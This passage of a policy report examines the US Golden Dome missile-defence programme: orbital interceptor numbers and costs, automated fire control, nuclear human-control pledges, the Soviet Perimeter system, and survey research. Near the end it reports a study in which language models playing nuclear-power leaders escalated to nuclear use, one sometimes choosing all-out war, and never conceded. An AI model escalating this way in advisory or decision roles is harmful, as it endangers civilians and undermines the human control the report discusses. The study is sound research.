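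General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, described these two stages on 17 September 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) calls his remarks the first public details of how the Pentagon will carry out the order. The first stage connects existing systems and gives priority to defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". Decapitation means a surprise attack on national leaders, and a rogue nation is a hostile country with few missiles, such as North Korea. The second stage adds new technology, such as directed-energy weapons.

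Twelve companies are competing to build the orbital interceptors, under agreements worth up to $3.2 billion. In August 2026, all 12 passed the first of four milestones, ground tests of components such as spacecraft engines and the data links from sensors to interceptors. In flight tests from 2027, they must send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first to do so another $40 million. The Pentagon may still decide against building the full constellation. *Les fausses promesses du Golden Dome* (Wohrer and Fayet, 2026), a study from the French institute Ifri, quotes Guetlein as saying he will not build the interceptors if they prove unaffordable or impossible to produce in sufficient numbers.

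Nine companies are writing the command-and-control software together. The original six included Anduril, Palantir, Scale and SpaceX, and three large defence contractors joined later. The group meets every week and can expel a member that performs badly.

The programme tested this software in the summer of 2026, including in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) that the tests were meant to validate the software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the largest areas the military had ever used. Another official said in November that the command system had "passed with flying colors", but the Pentagon has released few details. Tests on a range can show that a radar's data reaches the right launcher, but they cannot reproduce a mass attack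 by an enemy who has studied the defence, so Parnas's objection still stands.

Funding is also uncertain. Congress provided about $24 billion in July 2025, including $5.6 billion for orbital interceptors. For 2027 the Pentagon requested only $398 million in the regular budget and $17.1 billion in a special budget bill. The Senate majority leader has suggested that the bill is unlikely to pass. Guetlein warned in August that the programme was at risk without an agreement on funding. In November Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget instead, and asked for an independent estimate of the total cost.

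### Why one estimate is six times the other

Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), puts it at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The longer period explains only part of the gap, because CBO's figure averages about $60 billion a year and Guetlein's averages $18.5 billion.

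| | Pentagon | CBO |
|---|---|---|
| What the estimate covers | The system the Pentagon plans to build, whose design is secret | A hypothetical system that would do what Trump's order asks |
| Orbital interceptors | Number not public | 7,800 in orbit at a time, each replaced after about five years |
| Money from other military budgets | May pay for some of the weapons, on top of the $185 billion | Included in the estimate |

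Orbital interceptors account for $743 billion of CBO's total, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. The Pentagon plainly does not intend to buy 7,800 of them for $185 billion, so its system must have far fewer interceptors, much cheaper ones, or other funding.

Guetlein said CBO "did not estimate the architecture that we're building," TribLive reported. He also complained that CBO had not consulted his office, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*. But David Mosher, who directs CBO's national security analysis, says the Pentagon refused CBO's requests for briefings. Each estimate may be right for the system it covers, in which case $185 billion will not pay for the defence that Trump's order describes.

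### Why each missile requires hundreds of interceptors

Orbital interceptors attack a missile in its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning. The exhaust makes the missile easy to find, and it has not yet released its warheads and decoys. To reach it in time, the interceptors must already be in low orbits. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) gives the altitude as 300 to 500 kilometres. A satellite at that height circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and spends most of that time too far from any enemy missile field to intercept a launch.

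Suppose the interceptors orbit at 400 kilometres, spread evenly around the Earth, and each can reach a missile up to 800 kilometres away. They occupy a sphere with a radius of 6,771 kilometres, the Earth's 6,371 plus 400. The share of them within reach of a given launch is roughly the area of a circle with a radius of 800 kilometres divided by the area of that sphere:

π × 800² / (4π × 6,771²) ≈ 1/290.

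Keeping one interceptor in range at all times therefore takes about 290 in orbit. Firing two interceptors at each of ten missiles launched together requires 20 in range, or about 5,700 in orbit. CBO estimates that the same task takes 7,800 interceptors, so it assumes that only about one in 390 is in range.

An interceptor travelling at four kilometres a second covers 800 kilometres in 200 seconds. If it has only 100 seconds, it can reach only 400 kilometres, and the number of satellites needed quadruples.

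Lair and colleagues calculated constellation sizes for three threats, using a method that two supporters of Brilliant Pebbles published in 1990. It gives the number of interceptors as

*M* × 4 × (*R* / (*vt* + *r*))² × sin *L*.

Here *M* is the number of missiles launched together, *r* is the radius of the launch area, *R* is the Earth's radius, *v* is the interceptor's speed, *t* is the time available to reach the missile, and *L* is the northernmost latitude the system must cover. The last factor reduces the total because the satellites do not need to fly over latitudes with no enemy missiles.

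The densest Chinese silo field has 110 silos within about 25 kilometres of its centre. Its missiles probably burn for about 190 seconds. If the defence takes 30 seconds to detect a launch and release an interceptor, the interceptor has 160 seconds left and can travel 640 kilometres at four kilometres a second. The formula gives about 248 interceptors for each missile, or about 27,300 for all 110.

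| Target | Missiles launched together | Interceptors if release takes 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean mobile missiles that burn for 100 seconds | 4 | 3,830 | 5,646 | 9,141 |
| Chinese silo field, 190 seconds | 110 | 22,985 | 27,319 | 33,007 |
| Russian Sarmat silo field, 245 seconds, plus 100 to release warheads | 34 | 2,420 | 2,646 | 2,906 |

These figures are for one interceptor per missile, so firing two at each would double them. For comparison, SpaceX's Starlink, the largest constellation, has about 10,500 satellites.

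The Russian figures are low partly because they allow interceptors to hit the Sarmat up to 100 seconds after its engines stop, when it may already have released most of its warheads. The North Korean figures are high because they assume a 100-second burn. Lair and colleagues chose that number to illustrate how much burn time matters, and North Korea may not have such a missile. US officials said North Korea's Hwasong-15 burned for 289 seconds. With that burn time and a 30-second release, the formula gives only about 410 interceptors for four missiles. A defence against the slower-burning North Korean missiles is therefore much more practical than one against China.

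Faster interceptors reduce the number of satellites needed but require bigger boosters. For the Chinese field, interceptors that fly at eight kilometres a second would cut the constellation from 27,319 satellites to 7,094. Each satellite would weigh about 5,400 kilograms instead of 715, and the initial cost would rise from $118 billion to $171 billion. These costs assume $1.3 million for each interceptor, which Lair and colleagues call unrealistically cheap. At CBO's average of $22 million per satellite, the constellation with slower interceptors would cost about $600 billion. About a fifth of the satellites would need replacing every year because of drag from the thin air at that altitude.

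### A decision in seconds

The defence loses much of the boost phase before it can fire. A 2003 study by the American Physical Society estimated that clouds could hide a missile until it climbed to seven kilometres, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Determining its direction takes another 15 to 20 seconds. Better sensors have probably shortened these times, and Lair and colleagues treat releasing interceptors 45 seconds after launch as generous to the defence. Releasing them after 15 seconds would require a breakthrough in sensors and highly automated command, and would leave people with "functionally no decision time".

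The longer officers take to decide, the more interceptors the constellation needs. One more minute would raise the release time from 45 seconds to 105, and the constellation for the Chinese field would grow from about 33,000 interceptors to about 91,000. On Blair's timeline for nuclear warning, the teams give their verdict at minute four, 50 seconds after a missile that burns for 190 seconds would have shut down its engines.

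A person could still supervise the system. Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the 12 companies in the interceptor competition, told Defense One (2025) that AI-enabled fire control would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A person in the loop must approve each shot, while a person on the loop watches the system and can intervene. Intervening takes time too, and automation bias makes people less likely to do it. An officer who has ten seconds to stop a shot and sees only what the software displays provides little protection against the software's errors.

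Each layer of CBO's hypothetical system could keep operating if it lost contact with national command. This would make the defence harder to disable, but someone would have to authorise the interceptors to fire before the connection failed.

### Who decides when the machines take over

Guetlein said on 14 September 2026 that under the Pentagon's approach, command can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and shift gradually towards automation if the threat accelerates. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) support Golden Dome but object that he did not say who controls this shift. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take by itself, and what happens if an enemy learns what triggers the shift.

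An enemy with that knowledge could keep tensions low before an attack, so that the system would still be waiting for human approval when it launched its missiles. Or it could provoke the shift to automatic firing and then launch cheap rockets to use up the interceptors.

Guetlein's peacetime setting also fits poorly with his stated priority. A decapitation attack is meant to be a surprise, so it might well come while people have to approve every shot, and orbital interceptors would probably fire too late. The Pentagon could leave them on automatic all the time, or rely on ground-based interceptors, which attack missiles later in flight and give people more time to decide. The first stage, which uses existing systems, takes the second approach, so the problem becomes serious only if the orbital layer goes ahead.

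Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest copying Israel's Home Front Command, whose system can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection without human approval. Officials wrote its rules in advance and have refined them against thousands of real launches. This is a sensible model for setting the rules, but destroying someone's rocket by mistake is more serious than sending people to shelters unnecessarily. The United States also has no comparable record of mass attacks by long-range missiles to use in refining its rules.

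Human control also fails. Gopalaswamy and Dant point to the drones that flew over a Virginia air base on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023, when no one had the authority to act. A month later, nobody fired at a drone that arrived in Jordan as a friendly drone was returning, and it killed three US soldiers. These cases support setting clear rules in advance, but they don't show that software would have judged the drones correctly.

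### A shield after a first strike

A shield too small to stop a full attack may still stop a weakened one. Suppose an opponent has 100 missiles and the shield can fire two interceptors at each of ten of them. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of success, both will miss their target 4 percent of the time. Against all 100 missiles, the shield would stop nine or ten, and at least 90 would get through.

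Now suppose the United States strikes first and destroys 90 missiles on the ground, leaving only ten for the shield to stop. On average 0.4 of them get through, and the chance of stopping all ten is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66 percent. Critics therefore fear that a shield could "mop up" after a first strike. In the earlier model of striking or waiting, the shield lowers L1, the expected loss from striking first. It also makes the opponent more afraid of waiting, because the shield may intercept all of its surviving missiles.

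The attack would be harder than the example suggests. Destroying 90 percent of an opponent's missiles is very hard if many are on trucks or submarines, and the surviving missiles could carry decoys. The 66 percent figure also depends on interceptors failing independently, but one software error could make all of them miss. CBO expects that Russia or China could overwhelm its hypothetical system with the missiles they already have.

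Russian and Chinese fear of the shield may not depend much on how well it works. As with the tracking of mobile missiles, their planners can count the satellites but cannot test the software, so they have reason to assume the worst. The United States could not be confident in the shield without a realistic test, so it might frighten its rivals without gaining a defence it could rely on.

A defence against decapitation could also make a crisis safer. In the earlier example, vulnerable command links raised L2 from 100 to 200, which lowered the threshold for striking first from 0.6 to 0.3. A shield that protected leaders and command posts would bring L2 back to 100 and the threshold back to 0.6, so a president would feel less pressure to act on an uncertain warning. But if it also cut L1 from 60 to 30, by stopping an enemy's weakened retaliation, the threshold would fall to 0.3 again. Defences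 that protect only the command system are therefore better for stability than ones that cover the whole country.

### More missiles, faster missiles and attacks on the interceptors

Adding missiles is the most obvious response. In the calculation for the Chinese silo field, the United States must add about 248 interceptors to counter each extra missile. Even at the low prices that Lair and colleagues assume, those interceptors cost about $1.1 billion at first and $210 million a year afterwards. These figures apply only if China fires the extra missile together with the rest of the field. Missiles elsewhere add less to the cost, because the satellites pass over every launch site at the latitudes they cover.

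Shortening the boost phase may work even better. Richard Garwin, a physicist who criticised Brilliant Pebbles in 1990, thought a solid-fuelled missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were only 5 percent heavier. If the Chinese missiles burned for 100 seconds instead of 190, the constellation would need about 130,000 interceptors instead of about 27,300. An attacker could also give each warhead its own small engine, so that an interceptor arriving after the boost phase could destroy only one warhead. Russia tested this in 2017.

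China could also use up the interceptors with cheap rockets whose exhaust resembles that of a real missile. Lair and colleagues think a faster, more automatic defence would be easier to fool this way. A system more cautious about firing would waste fewer interceptors but stop fewer real missiles.

These responses are expensive for the United States, but Lair and colleagues argue that they are mostly harmless to stability. The researchers worry more about attacks on the satellites themselves. China and Russia have tested missiles that can destroy satellites in low orbit, and Russia has equipped its mobile missile units with lasers that can dazzle satellites' sensors. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that undefended pebbles would cost about 40 times as much as the small missiles needed to shoot them down. Today's anti-satellite missiles are probably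 much more expensive than those in the study. An attacker would need to destroy only the satellites within reach of its launch area, about 20 of the 7,800 in CBO's design at any moment, but it would have to act quickly because others would arrive within minutes. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable far more satellites, so the shield gives Russia another reason to keep the weapon it has reportedly developed.

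The interceptors could also serve as anti-satellite weapons, as Wohrer and Fayet note. Satellites in low orbit would be the easiest targets, but the interceptors could also threaten the warning satellites far above them. Climbing from 400 kilometres to geostationary orbit takes about 2.4 kilometres a second of extra speed, less than the 4 kilometres a second assumed above. The trip would take about five hours, and an interceptor would need sensors and batteries designed for it. Russia and China could not tell from the ground whether the interceptors had this equipment. They might therefore see the constellation as a threat to their missile warning as well as to their missiles, which would add to the crisis instability that Acton describes.

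### Russian and Chinese objections

Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman of Russia's Foreign Ministry, condemned Golden Dome in May 2025. According to Wohrer and Fayet's summary, she argued that strategic stability depends on a link between offensive and defensive weapons, which an unlimited shield would break. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted that link in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which tightly limited defences so that each side could count on being able to retaliate. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Zakharova also objected to US plans to destroy missiles before launch, which she likened to a disarming first strike. The mop-up scenario requires both such plans and a shield.

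China and Russia had criticised the programme in a joint statement earlier that month. China accuses the United States of violating the principle that countries should use space peacefully, although the Outer Space Treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. According to Wohrer and Fayet, Chinese experts fear a new arms race, a United States more confident about using force, and accidents during boost-phase interception. For example, if an interceptor hit the booster but left the warhead intact, the warhead would land short of its target, perhaps in a third country.

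These objections are partly self-serving, since both countries are building anti-satellite weapons. Some Russian analysts told Wohrer and Fayet in private that Golden Dome might benefit Moscow if the United States wasted money on it that could have gone to offensive weapons. That view is hard to reconcile with the official alarm, though a government might think the shield will probably fail and still prepare for the chance that it works.

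CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, by Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton, a former senior Pentagon official, rejects the argument that Golden Dome would create instability. Swope and Dalton note that China has tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020 and that Russia is fielding new kinds of nuclear weapons. In their view, neither country wants a balance, so American restraint would not preserve one. They expect both countries to develop countermeasures but do not see this as a reason to stop, just as the United States kept stealth aircraft even though rivals would try to detect them. They find it hard to imagine either country launching a massive first strike because of Golden Dome, and hope it may push both into arms control talks.

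Swope and Dalton are right that the Chinese build-up began before Golden Dome and would probably continue without it, but the shield could still have an effect. In 2018, President Putin presented several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo, as an answer to US missile defences. The comparison with stealth aircraft also has limits, because a stealth aircraft does not by itself threaten a country's whole ability to retaliate. An immediate first strike is very unlikely, but critics worry more about a later crisis in which both sides keep their forces on higher alert.

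The narrower goals that Guetlein announced in September partly address the Russian and Chinese objections. A defence against a few North Korean missiles would not stop a Russian retaliation, and a defence of command posts would not protect American cities. But the first stage is still partly aimed at Russia and China, because they are the countries best able to attempt a decapitation attack. The wider goals of Trump's order also still stand, and a second stage could extend the system. Publishing a limit on the number of interceptors would be more convincing than a statement of intent, because other countries could check it by counting the satellites.

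### How much of the danger comes from AI

Senior military leaders see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. The Pentagon has not published which tasks AI would do. Some of the most urgent tasks need no machine learning. For example, with 20 interceptors in range of ten missiles, there are about 670 billion ways to assign one interceptor to each missile, but standard optimisation methods can find the best assignment in a fraction of a second. The designers of Brilliant Pebbles planned to automate interception decades before modern AI.

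Most of the effects on stability would remain if all the software followed fixed rules, because they come from missile defence and from placing it in orbit. Russia and China would still doubt that they could retaliate, and they would still build more missiles and prepare to attack the satellites. Automation matters mainly because it makes the orbital defence possible. If people had to approve each shot, the defence would need far more satellites.

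Machine learning is more likely to matter in distinguishing an attack from a harmless launch. It might do this better than fixed rules because it could learn from the many space launches each year. But, as in missile warning, it would have no real attacks to learn from. If 300 rockets a year carried satellites into orbit and a permanently automatic system mistook one in 1,000 for an attack, it would fire at a peaceful rocket about once every three years. Advance notice of launches would prevent many of these mistakes.

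Such a mistake would be much less destructive than a nuclear launch, but shooting down a Chinese rocket, particularly one with a crew, could start or worsen a crisis. Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear use do not cover the interceptors, because they carry no nuclear warheads. Wohrer and Fayet also worry that AI in Golden Dome's command system could speed up a crisis if the United States relied more on launch on warning. The danger would be greatest if the interceptors and the nuclear warning teams used the same software. A false track could then set off the interceptors and also reach the president as a warning of attack, and officers might take the interceptors' response as confirmation. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon plans to connect the two systems this way, but Golden Dome is meant to combine data from as many sensors as possible, and the infrared satellites already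 serve both missile defence and nuclear warning.

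## The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear use

The United States, Britain, France and China have all promised to keep people in control of nuclear use. Their promises differ in a few words, and those words determine whether a promise limits the software that warns of an attack.

### What governments have promised

In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They made the promise in a joint working paper submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review that October, the Biden administration made the same promise for decisions by the president, saying it would keep a human "in the loop".

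"Informing" is the most important word because it covers both the officers who assess a satellite alarm for the president and the analysts who estimate whether an enemy is preparing to attack. A program that did either job with no person involved would break the pledge. But neither text defines which actions are critical or how much the person must do. An officer who had one minute to approve a program's assessment, without seeing the raw sensor data, would arguably satisfy the wording, although automation bias would make the approval nearly worthless.

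On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This brought in China, which US officials had publicly urged to make such a statement, but the wording is narrower, covering the decision but not the software used to warn leaders that an attack has begun. The two presidents did not define their terms or set up a way to check compliance, and Biden left office two months later. A policy statement that Congress passed in December 2024 also concentrates on the last step, requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Russia has not joined any of these commitments.

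The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which systems that use AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

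Mexico and five other parties to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons proposed the resolution. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly record. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from Singapore, notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained.

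| Text | Who made it | What people must control | Does it cover warning and analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2022 | France, UK, US | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if they count as "critical" |
| Posture review, 2022 | US | The same, for the president's decisions | Yes, if they count as "critical" |
| Biden–Xi understanding, 2024 | China, US | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
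| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | 118 states, but no nuclear-weapon state | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, inside those systems |

France and the United Kingdom voted against a resolution that quotes their own promise with approval. The most likely reason is the resolution's scope, since its demand covers the whole command system, much of which has run automatically for decades. The Assembly also called the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a position nuclear powers rarely endorse. The United States objects more broadly to UN rules on AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation as warning against "a global governance regime" for AI, though it was discussing a separate resolution on military AI in general.

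None of the four texts covers missile defence, but a defence system could still come under the 2022 wording if its software also fed the nuclear warning centres, because it would then help to inform the president. Intelligence software that searches for an opponent's mobile missiles is harder to classify. If it guides a conventional strike on the launchers, none of the texts applies, because no one has decided to use a nuclear weapon.

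By late 2026, more governments had addressed the subject, but these questions remained unsettled. In October, India told the UN that only humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Marathi-language outlet Pudhari News (2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to the nuclear ban treaty called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those countries boycotted the UN conference that issued the call, as WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports.

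Days earlier, a Mexican diplomat, Braulio Fausto, had warned a forum in New York that fast AI processing could leave leaders less time to deliberate and calm a crisis. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that he also saw possible benefits, such as identifying threats more accurately. His concern is mostly about the steps before a decision, which the China–US wording does not cover.

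### Perimeter

The Soviet Union is the country known to have come closest to letting a machine order nuclear retaliation. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, entered service in the mid-1980s. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Special rockets would then fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

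Former Soviet officers disagree about whether Perimeter needed the officer in the bunker to launch. Varfolomei Korobushin, once deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in 1992 that in a crisis it could launch the missiles automatically, triggered by light, radioactivity and pressure. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on the system, said that the duty officers made the last decision. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) supports Yarynich and says that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. Yarynich's account is more detailed and fits Schwartz and Horowitz's description of the system, but Russia has never published the design. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

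Even Yarynich's version shows how little a promise about the final decision can require. The system would comply with the wording Biden and Xi agreed on, because a person would decide whether to launch. But that person would be cut off from the leadership and would know almost nothing about the war except what the machine reported.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, confident that the country would retaliate even if he died. In the earlier model of striking or waiting, fragile command links create pressure to strike first, and a reliable backup for the launch order would offset at least part of that pressure.

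The danger is a false trigger. Suppose that in a crisis the sensors have a one in 1,000 chance of mistaking something else for a nuclear explosion, and the link to the leadership has a one in 100 chance of failing. If these failures are independent, the chance of both is one in 100,000. But one large accident near the capital might cause both. In the worst case, the link would fail whenever the sensors made a false detection, and the chance of both would be one in 1,000.

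The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter an enemy. Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993, after the Cold War. A government that announced such a system might use it very differently.

### Threatening to let a computer decide

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer might work in the same way, because the risk of retaliation would not stop a computer from launching unless someone had programmed it to account for that risk.

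Three survey experiments in Britain tested this. Participants first read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Some read that Putin would decide whether to launch, and others that an AI system would launch automatically once Russia's warning systems detected the NATO attack.

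The first survey, in September 2023, covered 800 members of the public. After the vague threat, 35 percent thought nuclear use was more likely than not if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit one. Automation added to the effect. Participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher, when the computer was in charge than when Putin was. With the computer in charge, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent with Putin in charge.

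A second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision "rather than Putin". The automated threat remained more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. The third survey, in October 2024, used the same milder wording with 117 members of Parliament.

| Average answer from 117 MPs | Vague threat | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
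|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing it, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs thus found the automated threat no more believable than the ordinary one, but they were slightly less willing to defy it. Support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower under the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought voters would more readily forgive them for backing down. Both explanations are guesses, and the effect, 0.18 on a seven-point scale, is small.

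The experiments are good evidence of how the threat affects people who believe the system is on. Participants read that British and US intelligence had confirmed this. In a real crisis, Russia would have trouble proving it, because foreign governments cannot inspect the software and would suspect that Putin had kept a way to switch it off. The surveys also measured only the threatened side's first reaction, so they could not show whether Russian leaders would accept the risk to themselves.

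In 1979 and 1980, US officers held threat assessment conferences about once every 160 days. If an automatic launcher fired on false alarms that often, it would have about a 17 percent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake during a 30-day crisis. A leader who only wanted to frighten an opponent might therefore prefer to claim to have such a system without building one.

### Language models in simulated crises

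A leader might keep full control of the launch decision and still take bad advice from software. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London studied how language models behave in a nuclear crisis by having them play the leaders. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

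The players led two rival nuclear superpowers. On each turn, both assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do, from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that the move was accidental.

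Counting both sides of the game it played against itself, each model led a country 14 times.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game's accidents raised its choices to the top of the scale. Those choices, a final nuclear warning in one case and a wide nuclear campaign in the other, were already close to the top.

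No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks also rarely made opponents retreat. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without a deadline, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six cases and lost every game against the other models. With one, it reached that level in all eight cases and won 75 percent of its games. If the 14 cases were independent, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about three times in 1,000. The differences between the models in the table's first column are much weaker evidence, because the gap between 12 of 14 and 9 of 14 could easily be due to chance. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain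 part of the change.

A model that looks cautious in one test setting may be aggressive in another. A military that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises, without a deadline, would have judged it too passive. The deadline in the game was a known turn on which the losing side would lose for good. It did not simulate having seven minutes to think, so the result does not show how a model would advise a president during a missile alarm.

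Simulated play is weaker evidence about real war. The models were playing characters, including a leader described as tolerant of risk, and nobody would die if they chose badly. A model asked to advise a president might behave differently from one told to be the president. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of Payne's games, presumably far more often than in real crises. No people played the same games, so the results cannot show that humans would have been more careful, though Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

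The two dangers do not depend on satellites. A leader can threaten automatic retaliation with a system that uses radar or, like Perimeter, sensors on the ground. The British survey text mentioned Russian warning satellites, but only as one way for Russia to detect a NATO attack. Payne's models escalated in response to written descriptions of a crisis, and a government could give a model the same kind of text without any satellite images. Both experiments therefore support concern about AI in nuclear decisions, but not a claim about space.

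### Separate talks for each subject

Diplomats mostly discuss nuclear weapons, space weapons and military AI in separate meetings. The nuclear talks are in the worst condition. New START expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty then failed, as those of 2015 and 2022 had.

New START had one provision that linked nuclear weapons to space. It barred the United States and Russia from interfering with the satellites and other technical means they used to check each other's compliance. When the treaty expired, both countries lost that protection as well as the limit on deployed warheads. The provision did not clearly cover early-warning satellites, and China was never a party to the treaty. But it shows that a nuclear treaty can protect satellites when each side needs them in order to trust the other.

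Talks on weapons in space continue in a UN working group with a mandate until 2028. The United States and its allies have generally preferred rules on behaviour, such as a ban on destructive anti-satellite tests, while Russia and China want a treaty against placing weapons in orbit. The disagreement is partly about verification, because other countries can detect a cloud of debris more easily than they can learn what a satellite carries.

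Military AI has several forums of its own. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that it was on the agendas of many bodies inside and outside the UN in 2025. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 that December to hold informal exchanges on the subject, with Russia and the United States among those opposed. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the resulting meeting in Geneva in June 2026 dealt mostly with conventional war. Some participants warned about AI in nuclear command, and many insisted that humans must make nuclear decisions.

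A different group in Geneva discusses autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. According to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the group committed in November 2026 to developing rules by 2028, though Russian opposition weakened the agreement. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the UN had announced another effort on military AI in October.

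An orbital missile interceptor concerns nuclear negotiators because it could weaken retaliation, space negotiators because it is a weapon in orbit, and AI negotiators because software may determine when it fires. Since these groups meet separately, each could reasonably leave the interceptor to the others. Even within one subject, the states that most need to agree may refuse to. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes resolution 80/23 as a cautious step that great-power rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states will limit.

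### Joint talks or narrower measures

Joint talks would let governments trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. Russia wants limits on US missile defence, and the United States wants Russia to give up its reported nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Neither country would gain much from settling only the other's complaint, but a package could pair a limit on orbital interceptors with inspections of certain satellites before launch. Negotiators working only on AI or only on space could not offer this trade.

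If the talks are combined, a dispute over one subject can block agreement on all of them. If separate talks on three subjects each had an independent 40 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 78 percent of the time. If all three had to succeed together and their chances stayed the same, the package would succeed about 6 percent of the time. Combining the talks is worthwhile only if trades between subjects greatly raise those chances, which seems unlikely while the countries cannot complete a review of a treaty they already have.

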